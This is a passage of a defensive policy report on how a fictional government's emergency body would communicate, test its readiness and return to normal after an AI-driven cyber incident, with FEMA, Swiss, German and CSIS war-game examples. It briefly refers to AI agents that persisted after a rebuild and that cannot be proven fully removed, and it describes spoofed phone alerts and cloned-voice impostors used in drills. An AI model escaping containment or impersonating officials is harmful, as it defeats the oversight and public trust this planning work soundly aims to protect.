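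Planned staffing rises from about 50 people at the second level to nearly 100 at the third, where more than half would handle the press and media. Six would analyse public opinion, give behavioural advice and track false narratives, which seems few if thousands of synthetic clips were circulating. The guide acknowledges that an emergency can threaten communication channels, but the products it lists for the third level, such as national marketing campaigns, depend heavily on working screens and phones. Britain's separate advice to households is more practical for an outage. It suggests keeping a battery or wind-up radio, as does the US government's advice to its citizens.

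The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention trains officials to be first, be right and be credible, and to say what they do not yet know. Speed and accuracy conflict, as Hawaii's agency demonstrated, but if a government stays silent for an hour while it checks everything, people will hear fake statements first. It can resolve much of the conflict by quickly issuing a short statement that contains only what staff have confirmed and promises another at a fixed time.

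### Letting people check that a statement is official

A decision body can share secret codes with 21 people but not with ten million, because an adversary would get them too. The public needs a way to verify official statements that works even when the adversary knows the method.

Phone alerts alone are not enough, because they can be faked. FEMA's system checks an American agency's digital certificate before passing its alert on, but a phone does not check that the mast sending the alert is genuine. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder calculated in 2019 that four small transmitters could send a false presidential alert to about 90% of the phones in a stadium of nearly 50,000 people. Broadcasters are vulnerable too. In 2013 intruders used default passwords to make television stations in Montana and elsewhere warn viewers that the dead were rising from their graves.

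An official statement is harder to fake when it appears in several places that share no equipment. The fictional country could tell people every year that, in an emergency, official statements are broadcast on public radio on the hour and staff post the same text on the door of every police station. Anyone who received a video of the prime minister at 7.20 could then check it by listening to the radio at eight o'clock or walking to the police station. The police would need to receive the text over their own radio, because an intruder in the telephone network could otherwise change every posted copy at once.

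The seven o'clock statement might say:

> Statement 3, 7 p.m. Telephones in the north have not worked since noon. We do not know who is responsible. If you need an ambulance, go to the nearest police or fire station. Water and electricity are working normally. At 8 p.m. we will broadcast Statement 4 on this station and post it on police station doors.

The number helps people spot a missing or duplicate statement, but a forger can work out the next number. The number is therefore reliable only when combined with the fixed time and place. Digital signatures can help newsrooms, which have the software and staff to check them, but few listeners will do so. A telephone line for queries would soon be busy, and that afternoon it would not reach the north.

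A fixed timetable is too slow when people must move immediately. If a chemical plant is leaking, police officers would have to go from door to door. The government can also reduce the damage from fakes by announcing in advance what it will never request in a broadcast or message, such as money, passwords or the disconnection of hospital equipment. People who are unsure whether a message is genuine can still safely follow advice to fill a few bottles with water or check on a neighbour. But a false evacuation order could put thousands of people on the roads, so the public should expect an officer to confirm any evacuation order in person.

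## Testing the arrangements and returning to normal

The fictional country now has rules for its quorum, code cards for its ministers and a radio at each site, but its officials do not yet know whether these arrangements work. A satellite phone may have a flat battery, a deputy may have changed jobs, and the police officers who should post official statements may never have heard of this duty. Staff can find such faults before a crisis only by testing each part and recording what happens.

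### Five measures of readiness

West and Gologorsky (2026) argue in *Train as you fight*, a commentary on government cyber defence, that course certificates are poor evidence of readiness. They recommend repeating comparable exercises and recording speed and accuracy each time. In their example, an analyst completes a technical task with 50% accuracy in four hours, and 24 days later completes a similar one with 75% accuracy in three hours. The seven-seat body could track its own performance in the same way. The targets below are judgements, since no standard exists.

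| Measure | How staff take it | Example target |
|---|---|---|
| Time to quorum without notice | The duty officer calls at a random hour and stops the clock when four seats have proved their identity on one channel | 30 minutes on the usual channels, 60 on fallback channels |
| Members who pass authentication | Each of the 21 people answers a challenge and then tests the caller | 20 of 21 within two attempts |
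| False orders accepted | Staff send companies harmless test orders with wrong tags | None in 60 |
| True orders refused | Staff mix in the same number of test orders with correct tags | At most 3 in 60, and none after a call back |
| Time to notice a planted false feed | A controller alters one exercise display | Under an hour in four tests out of five |

Staff should always report false orders accepted alongside true orders refused, because a company that refused every order would score perfectly on the first measure. In tests of the false feed, the share in which somebody noticed in time is more informative than the average time taken to notice, which would leave out the teams that never noticed.

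A year of good test results is limited evidence that the arrangements work. If the body reached a quorum on time in all twelve monthly tests, it could still be failing about one time in five. If companies accepted none of 60 false orders, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 5%, and showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 orders with none accepted. These tests also show only how companies respond to forgeries as convincing as the staff can write.

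The result also depends on when the clock starts. During the cyberattack on the British Library on 28 October 2023, the continuity manager invoked the crisis plan at 9.15, and the senior crisis team met 45 minutes later, at 10.00, over WhatsApp because email was down, according to Databarracks' *Anatomy of a Crisis* (2026). But the library's own review put the first sign of trouble at 7.35, almost two and a half hours before the meeting, when a staff member could not reach the network. The fictional country's clock should start when the first report reaches the duty officer.

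### What FEMA requires

FEMA's 2024 directive sets a timetable for US executive agencies.

| How often | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Monthly | Test the alert rosters and contact lists, and report their readiness to FEMA |
| Quarterly | Test the procedure for alerting emergency staff, test primary and contingency communications, and send FEMA a self-assessment |
| Yearly | Exercise command and control of the agency, exercise the functions on which national leadership depends, test backup power, water and fuel at alternate sites, and train leaders, successors and delegates |
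| Every two years | Exercise their other essential functions, and show their records to FEMA's assessors |

After each exercise, an agency must hold a debriefing and write a report, and the officials responsible for the functions involved must validate the report. The agency should correct faults before the next yearly exercise, though longer-term repairs may continue beyond it.

The timetable is sound, but an agency could follow it and still be unprepared for an AI incident. FEMA's notification system sends emails, calls and texts to selected officials and records whether they respond in time. A response shows that someone has the phone, but not necessarily the official, and all three methods are ordinary channels. The required tests don't cover recognising an impostor or noticing false data. FEMA also wants tests to resemble the everyday work environment, which is sensible for a generator,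 but an AI incident might make that environment unavailable.

There is little public evidence of how well agencies comply. In 2004 GAO reported that none of the agencies it had reviewed could show that they followed all the continuity guidance then in force. Their plans listed between 3 and 399 essential functions each. For years FEMA's evaluators used the *Continuity Evaluation Tool*, a 66-page checklist covering the elements of the earlier directives, but the results for individual agencies do not appear to be public.

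In November 2025, Switzerland held an exercise simulating a hybrid attack that combined cyberattacks, disinformation and political pressure. The federal government, parliament and all 26 cantons took part, according to World Radio Switzerland's *Large scale crisis exercise this week*. On the morning of 6 November, the real system that gives the authorities a shared picture of the situation slowed down or became unreachable. Ziegler (2025), in *IT breakdown paralyzes major federal crisis exercise*, reports that cantonal crisis teams could not always tell which messages were current.

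The civil protection office had seen similar trouble in its 2024 exercise, so finding the fault once had not led to a lasting repair. The defence department's internal auditors warned in *Digitalisierung im Bevölkerungsschutz* (July 2025) that a cyberattack or power failure could paralyse large parts of the alert system. Another Swiss exercise, at the Gösgen nuclear plant, exposed a gap that an equipment test would not have revealed. Officials had forgotten children and pregnant women in the protective instructions, according to NZZ am Sonntag's *Das Katastrophenamt* (2025), which drew on the final report.

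### Exercises about AI

In June 2024 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, ran the US government's first AI exercise with industry. More than 50 experts from government and companies met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia, where they worked through an attack on a system that used AI and practised sharing information about it. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* records a second exercise with the same aim. On 30 January 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, discussed scenarios with police, fire and emergency-call officials in Fairfax County, Virginia. Its *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025) lists delayed responses and long shutdowns among the dangers discussed.

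A July 2026 war game for members of Congress came closest to testing how leaders cope with false information. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, set it during a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 past cyber operations played Beijing. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software, and won a target by having three more tokens there than the other side.

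The American players spread their defences widely. The agent first concentrated on West Coast ports, then added the software companies that serve shippers. In the third move it targeted the data that officials would use to forecast demand and route cargo. One game of three moves cannot show what China would do, and the token rule rewards concentrated attacks. But the agent looked for whatever the defenders had left uncovered, as an emergency body should expect an intelligent adversary to do.

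However, only the imaginary officials faced corrupted data. The lawmakers met in one room and received their briefings from the organisers. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) and the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) mention no loss of the players' own phones or information, nor do the published accounts of the CISA and Fairfax exercises and RAND's role-plays. AI companies rehearse too, but *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives have concentrated on the political aftermath of a disaster.

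Germany went further in 2023 with a national exercise simulating a cyberattack on the state. More than 60 ministries, agencies and other bodies took part, according to *Krisenmanagement in Deutschland* (2024). The Bavarian government reports that the fictional attack partly disrupted its ministries' internal and external communications, and that staff successfully tested satellite radio. It is unclear whether the exercise required anyone to stop using a working telephone.

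### One exercise in full

The fictional country could test most of its arrangements in one afternoon. Members know the fortnight of the exercise, but not the day. Three start in the capital, two at the alternate site and two in towns at least an hour away, so no four can walk to the same room. Controllers from outside the body run the scenario and place an observer with a watch and a notebook beside each group.

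| Time | What the controllers do | What a ready body does |
|---|---|---|
| 14.00 | Report agents that a cloud company cannot match to any customer | Calls all seven seats and starts a log |
| 14.15 | Close the video service to the players | Moves to mobile phones |
| 14.25 | Put the players' mobile phones in sealed bags | Switches on satellite phones for the window at 14.30 |
| 14.40 | Ring the duty desk with a cloned voice of the energy minister, who "votes" against isolating the northern exchanges | Asks for a line from her card, hangs up after two failures and calls her back |
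| 14.50 | Replay last week's call volumes on the display | Compares them with the printed sheet and asks a police officer at an exchange |
| 15.00 to 15.40 | Send the intake desk 400 reports, one of them true and urgent | Finds the true report and warns the people in danger within half an hour |
| 15.45 | Shut off the satellite phones | Uses HF radio, with a courier as a backup |
| 16.00 | Block the first copy of an order to the telephone company | Resends it under the same message number and gets a read-back |
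| 16.20 | Announce that mobile phones work again | Stays on the radio until independent engineers have reported |
| 16.30 | End the exercise and return the phones | Spends half an hour on what went wrong |

In an exercise, the players actually lose each channel. If a controller only told them to imagine that the phones were down, somebody would text an assistant, so the assistants have to hand in their phones too.

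At the start of each year, every minister consents in writing to the use of her voice, and the controllers draw one name by lot. The controllers clone that minister's voice on a computer with no network connection and erase the clone afterwards.

The true report among the 400 comes from a nurse, who says there is a gas leak at a fire station where the government has told people to seek help. No pending decision depends on her report, so it tests whether the desk also looks for danger to people who follow an existing order. Ten checkers, each taking four minutes per report, can check only 100 of the 400 in the forty minutes, so they must choose carefully which ones to check.

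The last test is easy to fail because everyone is tired and wants to use normal telephones again. The only evidence that the mobile network is safe comes from the company that runs it.

A single afternoon gives only one result for each measure, so the observers' notes on where messages stalled are more useful than the scores. The next exercise should use different tricks. If every unfamiliar caller is fake, members will learn to refuse all unfamiliar callers, so sometimes the caller with the bad line should be the real minister. An adaptive opponent like the one CSIS used would make the exercise harder to predict. The opponent should run on an isolated computer and pass its moves to a person, to avoid repeating the 2026 intrusions.

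### Keeping an exercise from looking real

NORAD's simulated attack in 1979 reached live displays, and Hawaii's 2018 drill became a public alert. The best protection against such mistakes is to run exercises on separate equipment. Where an exercise must use a live channel, for example to test whether the radio reaches the telephone company, the country could adopt these rules.

- Every message begins and ends with the word "exercise", and no script may contain "this is not a drill" or a similar phrase.
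- Order numbers from 900 to 996 are for exercises only. The printed list gives them harmless actions, such as ringing the duty desk to read out the time.
- Exercise codes come from separate sheets on coloured paper, so the exercise doesn't use up or reveal real ones.
- The companies, the emergency services and neighbouring governments know the dates beforehand.

An engineer who sees number 912 knows that nothing is at stake, which limits what harmless orders can test, but they still test whether she checks the tag.

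A real emergency can also begin during an exercise. On 11 September 2001 NORAD was running one, and when air traffic controllers reported the first hijacking an officer asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?" British forces use the phrase "no duff" to mark a real event during an exercise. The country could adopt a similar phrase and keep one duty officer, with a working telephone, out of the exercise. An adversary might label a genuine order "exercise" to make people ignore it, so anyone who receives a message with that label outside the announced dates should treat it as suspicious and ring the duty desk.

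### Why ministers skip drills

In 1998 a Senate committee complained that few agencies' top officials took part in exercises on terrorist attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises*. Congress asked for exercises that would involve them, and officials named the series TOPOFF, for "top officials". The series later shifted its focus from top officials to a much wider range of participants, the Congressional Research Service (2024) found, so the original problem may well have returned.

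Ministers have understandable reasons to avoid drills. A drill takes hours from a full diary and brings no credit, and a minister may forget a code in front of her staff. The organisers of the July 2026 war game asked reporters to leave so that lawmakers could speak more candidly. Keeping individual scores private therefore probably improves attendance, though the prime minister should see who took part.

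It is easier to refuse to postpone a drill if it is short. In one drill, the duty officer rings a minister at a random hour, and the minister reads three letters from her card, tests the officer in return and repeats one exercise order. On other days the drill might be to switch on the satellite phone in the next window. At ten minutes a month, these drills take two hours a year, less than the single afternoon above, and they will catch lost cards, flat batteries and outdated phone numbers. In 1977 Zbigniew Brzezinski reportedly tested the president's emergency evacuation by demanding a helicopter without warning, and it arrived far behind schedule. The guards reportedly did not expect it, which is a reason to tell armed staff about a drill beforehand.

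Short drills cannot test how seven tired people disagree over a poor connection, or what they do when two channels fail in a row. If a minister misses the full exercise, her deputy should take her place, and the duty officer should record that the minister remains untested.

### Deciding that a network is safe again

Reconstitution is the return from emergency arrangements to normal staff, sites and systems. FEMA requires each agency to appoint a manager for it, and recommends that this person have no other continuity duties. This is sensible because the people running the emergency have no time to plan the return to normal. The manager's status report covers personnel, facilities and records, which are the main things to know after a flood. After an AI incident, it is harder to tell whether an intruder is still in the repaired network.

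The company that runs a network knows most about it but also has the strongest interest in calling it safe. On 23 July 2025 a cyberattack disrupted POST, Luxembourg's national telecom operator. The Luxembourg government's *Crisis unit met up following identification of the cause* (2025) records that two days later POST's chief executive assured a government crisis unit that the attackers had not entered internal systems. He may have been right, but investigators were still working.

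The fictional country's rules already leave the decision to return to normal to a quorum vote, held after a report from engineers who do not run the network. Those engineers also should not work for the ministry that wants its telephone service restored, and they should answer four questions in their report.

1. How did the intruder get in, and when? Without a date, nobody can tell which backup copies are clean.
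2. Have staff rebuilt the system from copies older than that date, or only removed what they found?
3. Do the software and settings match the printed baseline, apart from changes in the paper log?
4. Has anything unexplained happened since the rebuild?

In October 2023, criminals attacked an IT provider for more than 70 German local authorities, and an outside firm took over the investigation the next day. r-tec's *Abschlussbericht Security Incident* traces the attack from first entry to containment and assesses how far the attackers might have spread. This is the right kind of evidence for deciding when to return to normal, but it takes time to gather. Services for over 1.6 million people were disrupted for months.

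A quiet period after the rebuild is weaker evidence that an intruder is gone than it seems, so monitoring cannot replace rebuilding. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an intruder remains, and engineers would have a 10% chance of noticing it each day. The chance that it remains falls to about 9% after 14 quiet days and about 2% after 30. If the intruder is patient and engineers would have only a 1% chance of noticing it each day, the chance that it remains is still about 24% after 30 quiet days.

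The body can use the same figures to decide when to stop waiting. Suppose each day on slow channels does half a unit of harm and returning to a compromised network does 50 units. If an intruder is present, another day's watch has a 10% chance of detecting them and so avoids an expected 5 units of harm. Waiting another day is therefore worthwhile while the chance that an intruder is present is above 10%. If that chance starts at 30%, the body would return to the network after 13 days without a detection.

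Systems can be put back into use before they are safe, even after ordinary checks and repairs. According to the British Library's review, staff investigated suspicious activity two days before the attack, found nothing obviously malicious and unblocked the account involved. OpenAI's agents were back within days of its July rebuild. In 2023 the security company Barracuda told customers to replace its hacked email gateways, whatever patches they had installed. Staff should therefore restore systems one at a time and keep the fallback channels running alongside them. The systems the public needs most urgently should come first, and the ministers' video service can come last.

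### New keys and old logs

Changing passwords on a compromised system only gives the intruder the new ones. Staff should first prepare a few clean computers, then replace the keys that certify everyone's identity, and only then change individual passwords. Microsoft's widely used login system accepts its previous master key as well as the current one, so administrators must change that key twice, some hours apart, to disable credentials an intruder forged with the old one.

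Paper cards need replacing too, because someone may have photographed them. Making 21 double-sided cards takes more than 40 hours, at about an hour of dice throwing per side, so staff should send out the sealed spare sets at once while they make new ones. A courier hands each card over in person. The old cards all expire at a fixed time, after the duty desk has confirmed that every member has a new one.

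The capital, the alternate site and the telephone company have kept separate logs, and their clocks disagree. Staff can align the logs using events that appear in two of them. If the capital recorded a call at 17.15 and the company recorded the same call at 17.09, the company's clock was six minutes behind the capital's, and an isolation it logged at 18.34 began at 18.40 by the capital's clock. A second shared event later in the day shows whether the clock was drifting. Staff can use message numbers to establish the order of events when the times are not enough.

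The mismatches that remain are the most valuable part of the exercise.

- An order in the sender's log but not the receiver's probably never arrived.
- An order with a correct tag in the receiver's log, but in no sender's log, suggests that somebody stole the secret numbers.

People who gave or carried out the orders should not do this work alone. An auditor could hold the original paper record while they explain the entries.

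### Decisions and powers that outlast the crisis

Once all seven ministers can meet, they should review every decision that deputies or delegates took. Orders that have expired need only an entry in the record. The ministers can confirm, change or end any order still in force from that day forward. They should not cancel an order retrospectively, just as a returning minister should not cancel a deputy's vote. Orders not confirmed within, say, three days should lapse, except those isolating equipment that engineers still consider dangerous.

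A devolution team must also hand back its work. FEMA requires plans to state how control will pass to the distant site and how it will return. The safest method is for the team to send a single signed message that gives the time of the handover and lists unfinished business, and for staff in the capital to read it back before anyone there gives an order.

Governments are often slower to give up special powers than to reopen offices. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it six times. Just before it ended in 2017, parliament wrote versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents renewed it for more than four decades. Ministers can always point to a remaining danger, and after an AI incident nobody could prove that every copy of the agent was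 gone.

An expiry date alone does not ensure that emergency powers end, since a majority can keep renewing them. South Africa's constitution makes repeated renewal harder. A state of emergency there lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. A simple majority of its members can do so once, for up to three months, and every later extension needs 60% of the members. However, a minority could then end powers that the country still needs.

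It helps to decide separately when to end the body's emergency powers and when to retire its emergency equipment. The ministers could give up the power to isolate exchanges after three weeks and still carry paper cards and satellite phones for a year, because carrying them does not restrict anyone else.
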